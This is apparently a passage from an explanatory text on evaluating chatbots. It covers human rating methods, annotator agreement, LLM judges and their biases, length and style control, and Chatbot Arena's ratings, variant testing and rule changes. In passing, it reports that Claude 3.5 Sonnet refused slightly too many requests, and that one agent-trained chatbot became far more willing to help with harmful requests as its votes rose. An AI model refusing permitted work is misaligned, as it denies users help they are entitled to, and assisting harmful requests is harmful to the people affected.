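Smith and colleagues expected the main chatbot to be better than all three opponents, so they took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. By that measure, no method was best against all three. All the pairwise methods detected the difference in length, presumably because it is obvious when two texts are side by side. Choosing at every turn worked best against the chatbot without dialogue training, which often wrote replies that made little sense in context. People notice such replies at once during a conversation but may miss them when reading it afterwards.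 Scoring the whole conversation worked best for detecting the small model's subtler weaknesses.

Some of the per-turn method's 90% comes from how the researchers counted. They ignored the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won most of the other five. If turns are independent, a chatbot that wins each one 70% of the time wins 84% of conversations. The same two percentages appeared when workers judged which of the two length versions was more interesting. Even counted turn by turn, the win rate against the chatbot without dialogue training was 80%, the highest in its column.

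A sensitive evaluation method can still be wrong about which chatbot is better. The chatbots in the first column differ only in the length of their replies. Workers often gave "information" or "detailed" as a reason for their choice, so a high win rate may mean that the longer replies were better, or simply that people are impressed by longer text.

Ratings also depend on when they are collected. The large model did very badly against the small one on the first turn, apparently because it was less likely to open with "Hi" or "Hello". Final scores followed the ratings of later turns more closely than those of earlier turns, which suggests that workers mostly remembered how the conversation ended. Scores for a single chatbot also varied from day to day, so the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time. Mixing per-turn and whole-dialogue judgements was a reasonable compromise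 but lost most of the per-turn method's advantage in the last column.

### Labelling what the chatbot did

A developer can ask whether particular things happened in a conversation instead of asking how good it was. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, which has 16 yes-or-no labels for each reply, such as whether the chatbot contradicts itself, misremembers what the user said, ignores the user or shows empathy. The team collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each about 30 messages long, and trained annotators on practice conversations before they labeled any of the 400.

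The usual measure of reliability is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance makes a large difference when faults are rare. In a follow-up, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) report that two annotators agreed on 93.1% of replies about whether the chatbot had contradicted itself. Each annotator saw a contradiction in only about 6% of replies, and two people marking that share at random would agree 88.4% of the time. The annotators therefore disagreed on 6.9% of replies, compared with 11.6% expected by chance, which gives an alpha of 1 − 6.9/11.6, or about 0.41.

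The next table shows the same calculation for two other labels. Workers from the same annotation company provided the ratings and choices, as Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) report in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*.

| Quality, and the label closest to it | Label on each reply | Rating of a conversation, 1 to 5 | Choice between two conversations |
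|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (contradicts itself) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Relevance (ignores the user) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Emotional understanding (shows empathy) | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The labels are more reliable than the ratings in all three rows, though not by much for consistency. The last column is based on only 54 pairs of conversations, so its figures are rough.

Researchers can also learn more from labels than from ratings about why people liked a conversation. Empathy, relevance and consistency predicted the rating given by the student who had chatted, and labels for these qualities usually predicted it better than ratings of them did. Violations of common sense, which appeared in 15% to 20% of replies, were among the strongest predictors, while factual knowledge hardly predicted the rating. However, the final set of labels took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared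 with under three minutes for a set of overall ratings.

Yes-or-no questions can still produce unreliable ratings. In the first ABC-Eval pilot, annotators had to keep up to nine labels in mind at once, and alpha was 0.18. It rose to 0.49 when the team split the work into smaller tasks, although the second group of annotators was also better educated. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), alpha was 0.42 for whether a chatbot claimed to have a body and 0.11 for whether it showed empathy. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reported a much higher median, 0.76, for labels of emotional overreliance and harm in conversations with companion chatbots. The median excludes 13 of the 49 labels because nothing in the final data matched them.

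### Which people do the rating

Besides the company's workers, Finch and colleagues used three other groups of raters: chatbot developers, students who had held the conversations, and students who only read them. Agreement between groups, measured by alpha, rarely exceeded 0.5. The groups agreed more on how the chatbots compared overall, especially when they gave ratings instead of choosing between conversations. The exception was the developers, who saw larger differences between chatbots than anyone else. There were only three developers, but the result supports the researchers' advice against using developers to find out what ordinary people think.

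In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied the choice of raters on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about the participants' values or controversial subjects. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four unnamed models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep replies under about 50 words, so that length would not decide the ratings.

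They ranked the models by how often each beat the others. When they drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied, so the winner could easily change from one sample to the next. Rankings also varied with the raters' location. Palm 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Each region supplied only a fraction of the participants, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and worse when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

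No model suited everyone. Among Americans who saw the most popular model beside three others, 45% made it their first choice, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers also simulated letting a group of 100 people pick one model for the whole country. An all-white group's choice tended to please the population slightly more than a representative group's choice did, but it pleased people who were not white less, and an average over all raters can hide that loss.

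All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the study still covers only part of the range of human opinion. Public voting sites and companies' A/B tests reach far more people, but their organizers don't choose who takes part.

### Language models as judges

Most of the studies in earlier sections used an LLM judge for at least some of their results. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice much of its early support. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. For example, a model writes a travel blog post and then rewrites it so that every sentence begins with A. When judging which model had answered better, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

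That result is now of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and a conversation of two questions is very short. Developers still check for the biases that Zheng and colleagues described.

**Position.** The researchers generated two similar answers to each question with the same model and showed them to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and in another 30% it chose whichever answer came first. Claude v1 did so in 75%. A model whose answers always came first would win all those cases regardless of their quality. Asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree removes this advantage. The test was deliberately hard, since even people might struggle to tell such similar answers apart.

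**Length.** One study tested whether models prefer longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

Models used as judges may favour their own answers. In one study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. A common precaution is to use a judge that isn't one of the models being compared.

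### Taking length out of a win rate

Swapping the order of two answers does nothing about length, because the longer answer is still longer. Instead, developers can estimate how much length affects the verdicts and subtract it. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts, with these invented results:

| | Prompts | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's reply is longer | 800 | 560 (70%) |
| A's reply is shorter | 200 | 80 (40%) |
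| All | 1,000 | 640 (64%) |

A simple model of the verdicts is

log-odds that A wins = q + c × ℓ

Here ℓ is 1 when A's reply is longer and −1 when it is shorter, c is the effect of length, and q is A's advantage when the lengths are equal. A win rate of 70% is a log-odds of 0.85, and 40% is −0.41. Solving the two equations gives q = 0.22 and c = 0.63. When ℓ is zero, the log-odds is 0.22, a win rate of 55.5%. More than half of A's 14-point lead over a 50% win rate therefore came from writing longer replies.

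The correction assumes that length has no value of its own. If A's replies are longer because they answer more of the question, the correction removes credit for real quality as well as for padding. The crowdworkers who praised BlenderBot's longer replies for their detail may have been right, but a length-controlled win rate would still have discounted their preference. It is therefore best to report both the raw and length-controlled win rates.

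### Judges on longer conversations

Early LLM judges were bad at following a conversation. In 2023, Finch and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the ABC-Eval labels and 1,634 chatbot replies. It labeled 696 of them as ignoring the user, while human annotators labeled about 170 that way. It overlooked what the speakers had already said, mixed up the order of events and attributed messages to the wrong speaker. GPT-3.5 cost two cents per label per conversation, while human annotators cost between 29 cents and $1.96.

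Tests from 2025 and 2026 show much closer agreement, particularly when the judge has written criteria to check. For *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people and six model judges graded replies in spoken conversations against a rubric. The models agreed with the human graders at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.87; kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance. *MultiTalk* (2026) tested judges on long spoken conversations with several participants. On 100 samples, the final scores from two mid-sized open models correlated with people's at 0.85 and 0.90. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a GPT-5 judge rated the quality of replies late in a conversation and matched the human verdict in 74 of 80 cases, though a single author supplied all the human verdicts.

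Other results are less reassuring. In *Conversation Coach* (2026), which describes a system for practising difficult conversations at work, four judges classified the size of the difference between two versions of the system on several qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.41, so the result depends partly on which judge a team uses. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that, on emotionally sensitive conversations, GPT-4o agreed with three human raters more about empathy and respectful tone than about the other qualities. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), judges' and people's average safety scores differed by only a few hundredths of a point, but averages can match even when judges and people disagree about many individual conversations.

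*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) warns that model judges get worse when a conversation is longer than they can handle, because models tend to overlook what is in the middle.

On this evidence, a good LLM judge can now replace a person in checking whether replies over several turns met a stated requirement. The tests provide much less evidence that a judge can tell which chatbot someone would rather keep talking to. Most of them come from teams that wanted to justify their own use of a judge, the samples are small, and the human raters often used the same criteria as the model. Most judges in the tests described earlier did little better than guessing on questions of taste, such as choosing between two competent stories. None of these comparisons include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

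### HAL turns conversational traits into a reward

Labels and judges can also supply a reward for qualities that nobody knows how to define. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tried this for human-likeness:

1. They took 557 games from a Turing test, in which a person chats with a human and a language model and has to say which is which.
2. GPT-5 guessed who was human in each game and gave its reasons. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the people who had played.
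3. The researchers condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."
4. GPT-5 rated how well each statement described each conversation, from 1 to 5. A simple statistical model then learnt how much weight to give each rating in order to tell humans from models. With only the 16 most useful statements, it was right 77% of the time.

The reward is the weighted sum of the 16 ratings. On a separate set of medical conversations, a randomly chosen human scored higher than a randomly chosen chatbot about 91% of the time, so the score reflects more than the habits of Turing-test players.

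The researchers then had several models write conversations for 1,800 invented patients, paired higher-scoring conversations with lower-scoring ones, and trained seven models on the pairs with DPO. In the human test, 69 people played a doctor and chatted with two simulated patients at a time. The trained version of one 14-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 61.8% for seeming human, compared with 53.6% for the original and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Each figure averages over both opponents and comes from a little over 200 comparisons, enough to suggest an improvement but not to measure it precisely.

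Because the reward is a sum of named traits, Hasan and colleagues could see what training had changed. The largest shift was towards brief, casual replies, the trait with the highest weight (1.37). The model's conversations also became more alike on several traits. Some weights are odd. Natural, idiomatic phrasing, for example, has a weight of −0.73, although GPT-5 had named it as a sign of a human. A model could therefore raise its score slightly more by becoming two points less natural than by becoming one point briefer. The weights describe what separated humans from chatbots in one set of games, where the traits overlapped, so optimising the traits one by one may not make a model more human-like. Human-likeness is also a narrower aim than quality. It suits a simulated patient for training doctors, but the researchers acknowledge that the same method could make a model better at impersonation.

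## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote, whereas most of the raters described so far were recruited by researchers or companies. LMSYS, a research organisation, opened the website in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. By May 2025 it had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena's leaderboard policy (2025). The votes serve as a public test of the models, and Arena also gives some of the votes and conversations to developers as feedback for training their models.

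### From votes to ratings

According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models that the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, with one rating per chatbot in place of one reward per reply:

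P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, so A's expected share of the votes between them is 1/1.56, or 64%. If B also leads C by 100 points, A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. Fitting finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable.

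A tie and a vote of "both are bad" both count as half a win for each model, so two excellent replies can have the same effect on the ratings as two useless ones.

### Style control

In 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked near the top of the leaderboard. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined some of its battles and found that it had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, while its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to the statistical model behind the ranking, and the ranking changed.

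With this style control, the log-odds that A wins become

0.00576 × rating gap + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × list items + γ₃ × headings + γ₄ × bold text

Each style term is a relative difference between the two replies, (A − B)/(A + B), so replies of 600 and 200 tokens give 0.5. The program divides this by the standard deviation of such differences. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights that Arena published in 2024, which were 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each of the others. With these weights, a reply that was one standard deviation longer, and otherwise equal, would win 56% of votes. Style control removes this advantage, worth 43 points, from the rating. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

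Tone may matter too. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emojis and sentiment, but warned that cheerful replies might also be better replies.

The same doubt applies to every style feature. Headings can make a weak answer look organised, but they can also help readers find what they need. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes in French on 116 models, from an arena run by the French government. They controlled for which model wrote each reply and for 13 features of its presentation. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. The odds were 8% higher for length and 17% higher for varied vocabulary.

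These effects are small in any one vote but add up in a ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the French arena's live leaderboard, switching on its own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking with seven tests that involve no votes, mostly of science, mathematics and coding. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. If style control removed only bias, one might expect agreement to rise. However, skill at mathematics is a poor guide to which model writes better advice. Settling whether style control removes only bias would take an experiment that shows people the same content with and without the formatting.

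Length mattered more in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the results. The longer reply won 72% of the decisive votes overall, 57% when the lengths were nearly equal, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of this preference was surely deserved, since a fifth of the lowest-rated chatbot's replies had fewer than 150 characters. Style control eliminated the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's own chatbot had over the best agent-trained one.

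Voters do care about accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used a language model to score the accuracy of replies in 128,317 English battles from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that, all else equal, a reply that scored 7 out of 10 would beat one that scored 3 in 73% of votes, but a perfect reply would beat one that scored 7 in only 57%. A reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60%. On these estimates, a reply with some errors can narrowly beat a perfect one if it is that much longer.

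### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

Meta's announcement had mentioned that the score came from an experimental chat version, and the company said afterwards that it experimented with many custom variants. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena replied that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected of developers. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised new rules.

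Voters preferred the experimental version, so its score accurately reflected their choices. But that score did not measure the model people could download.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had also been privately testing many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records covering 2 million battles and 243 models. They counted 27 anonymous Meta variants on the main arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. A developer could see each variant's score, publish the model it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

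Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. A single variant is as likely to be overrated as underrated. But if each score has a standard error of 10 points, or a 95% margin of about 20, the highest of ten scores will typically be about 15 points too high. The third column of the table assumes that the variants also differ in true rating, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

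| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best score over the average, identical variants | Same, variants that differ | Part of that lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 | +13 | +10 |
| 10 | +15 | +34 | +28 |
| 27 | +20 | +45 | +36 |

If the variants differ this much, most of the lead reflects a real advantage, but only at winning Arena votes. A developer who tests 27 variants is doing best-of-n sampling on whole models rather than replies, and this can favour qualities that voters overrate. A competitor who tests only one model can expect just an average variant.

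Singh and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. With margins of error around 20 points, this gap is ordinary noise, which is what they wanted to demonstrate. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

Their simulations are less convincing. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that such numbers depend on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and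 the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, or less once ties are counted. New votes cannot remove the advantage of picking the variant that voters actually prefer, but LMArena regards choosing a variant this way as a legitimate use of the site.

### Who gets the votes, and what they are worth

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while a smaller company's models appeared in at most 3%. The site had also stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

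To find out how useful the Arena data were, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data each time.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a small Llama model. LMArena pointed out that this involves no human votes, so the doubled win rate does not mean that the win rate on the site would double. The rest of the training mixture was also Cohere's own and covered subjects such as mathematics and code, so some of the gain may come from training on the kind of prompt in the test.

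Huang and colleagues come closer to testing training on real votes. After the first round of voting, each of their ten agents received its chatbot's 213 to 276 battles and had three more days to improve the chatbot. In a second round, eight of the ten chatbots narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's, which competed unchanged in both rounds. The median gain was 28 points with style control.

The chatbot that had ranked last gained the most, 172 points, and its median reply grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Another gained 98 points while its replies stayed about the same length, so the agents had learnt to do more than write longer replies. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. One chatbot gained 68 points while its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer). The agents could also use other data, and no group trained for the extra three days without the votes, so the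 experiment does not isolate the votes' effect.

### Arena's later rules

LMArena said that any developer had always been able to test as many variants as the site could handle, under a policy public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and to cap how many variants a developer could test, for instance at three at a time. LMArena's May 2025 policy did neither, but it promised a public list of retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants, LMArena would also mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

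Since then the rules have become stricter. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the site began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. In September it extended the warning label to any model that a developer had tested anonymously before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the Maverick problem by requiring developers who want a leaderboard score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the score if the models differ. The later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keep this condition and still let developers test several variants in private.

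### Voters who become harder to please

Ratings also depend on a vote meaning the same thing from one year to the next. Chen and colleagues checked this using models that never changed, such as dated versions that OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to alter. They found 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month and averaged 17% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' choices between the two models were much steadier, and the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change during 2024.

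Harder questions do not appear to explain most of the rise, which was nearly as large after Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It was still 1.3 points a month on easy English prompts. The rise also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher in their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The records contain no prompt text, so the questions may have changed in subtler ways. It is also unclear from the data whether voters had higher standards or were reading more closely.

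Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" at the start and 20.6% at the end. Over the same period, the models improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would have won about 78% of votes against an average one from May 2023.

This is good for the leaderboard, which depends on choices between two replies, but it is a problem for training on yes-or-no judgements such as thumbs-up votes, since a "good" from 2023 and a "good" from 2024 may not mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues suggest continuing to include some unchanged models and measuring the drift on those. When they estimated the drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 models fell from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

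### The best reply for whom?

A leaderboard shows everyone the same winner, which hides differences in voters' preferences. Fradkin and colleagues estimated these differences by allowing each feature of a reply to appeal to some people and put off others. The average voter slightly prefers a reply with a table, but 42% prefer one without. Emojis put off 46%, and 9% prefer shorter replies.

They then simulated a service that gets replies from ten models and shows the user one. They compared it with always showing the reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average.

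| How the service chooses | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| The best reply for the average user | 54% |
| The best reply for this user | 65% |
| The best of ten Gemini replies for this user | 61% |

Much of the benefit therefore comes from having several replies to choose from, even if one model wrote them all. Choosing replies to suit each user also favoured models with lower scores on standard tests. A service that learnt a user's tastes from 40 choices would reach 60%.

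Describing the user's tastes to Gemini in plain words did at least as well and required only one reply. Its predicted win rate was 68%, on a smaller set of prompts. But 42% of the gain over an ordinary Gemini reply came from links, which raise the predicted win rate whether or not they work.

Fradkin and colleagues scored these choices using preferences estimated from earlier votes, without having real users vote on them. They treated each vote as if it came from a different person, so they could not distinguish one person who wants a table today and a short answer tomorrow from two people with different tastes. The predicted gains depend on each person's tastes staying the same over time.

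### One vote, soon after reading

In Chatbot Arena, volunteers ask their own questions and vote for the reply they prefer of two, shortly after reading them. The votes are therefore a useful check on a reward model or an LLM judge, whose errors a developer can otherwise mistake for progress. Each vote covers only a small part of a long conversation.

Most votes follow a single exchange (89% in the French data). Bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one message, but by only 3% when they had written at least two. Perhaps a longer exchange gives people more to judge than appearance. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may also have had different questions and purposes.

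Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with one model into battles partway through, and in May it began counting these votes in its ratings. These battles involve harder requests and more context. They also introduced two biases, one towards the reply on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both when it fits the ratings. Voters are still choosing the next message, though, and can't see how the conversation would have gone with the other one.

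In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard for agents that goes beyond votes, using signals such as whether users download a file, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals have the usual problems of user feedback. One score rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September, Arena changed the score to count getting things right the first time.

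Consequences are harder to capture because they come after the vote. Anthropic's study of Claude found that people rated conversations below average after they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. An Arena voter who picks the more reassuring of two replies about chest pain votes, and usually leaves, before anyone knows whether the reassurance was justified.
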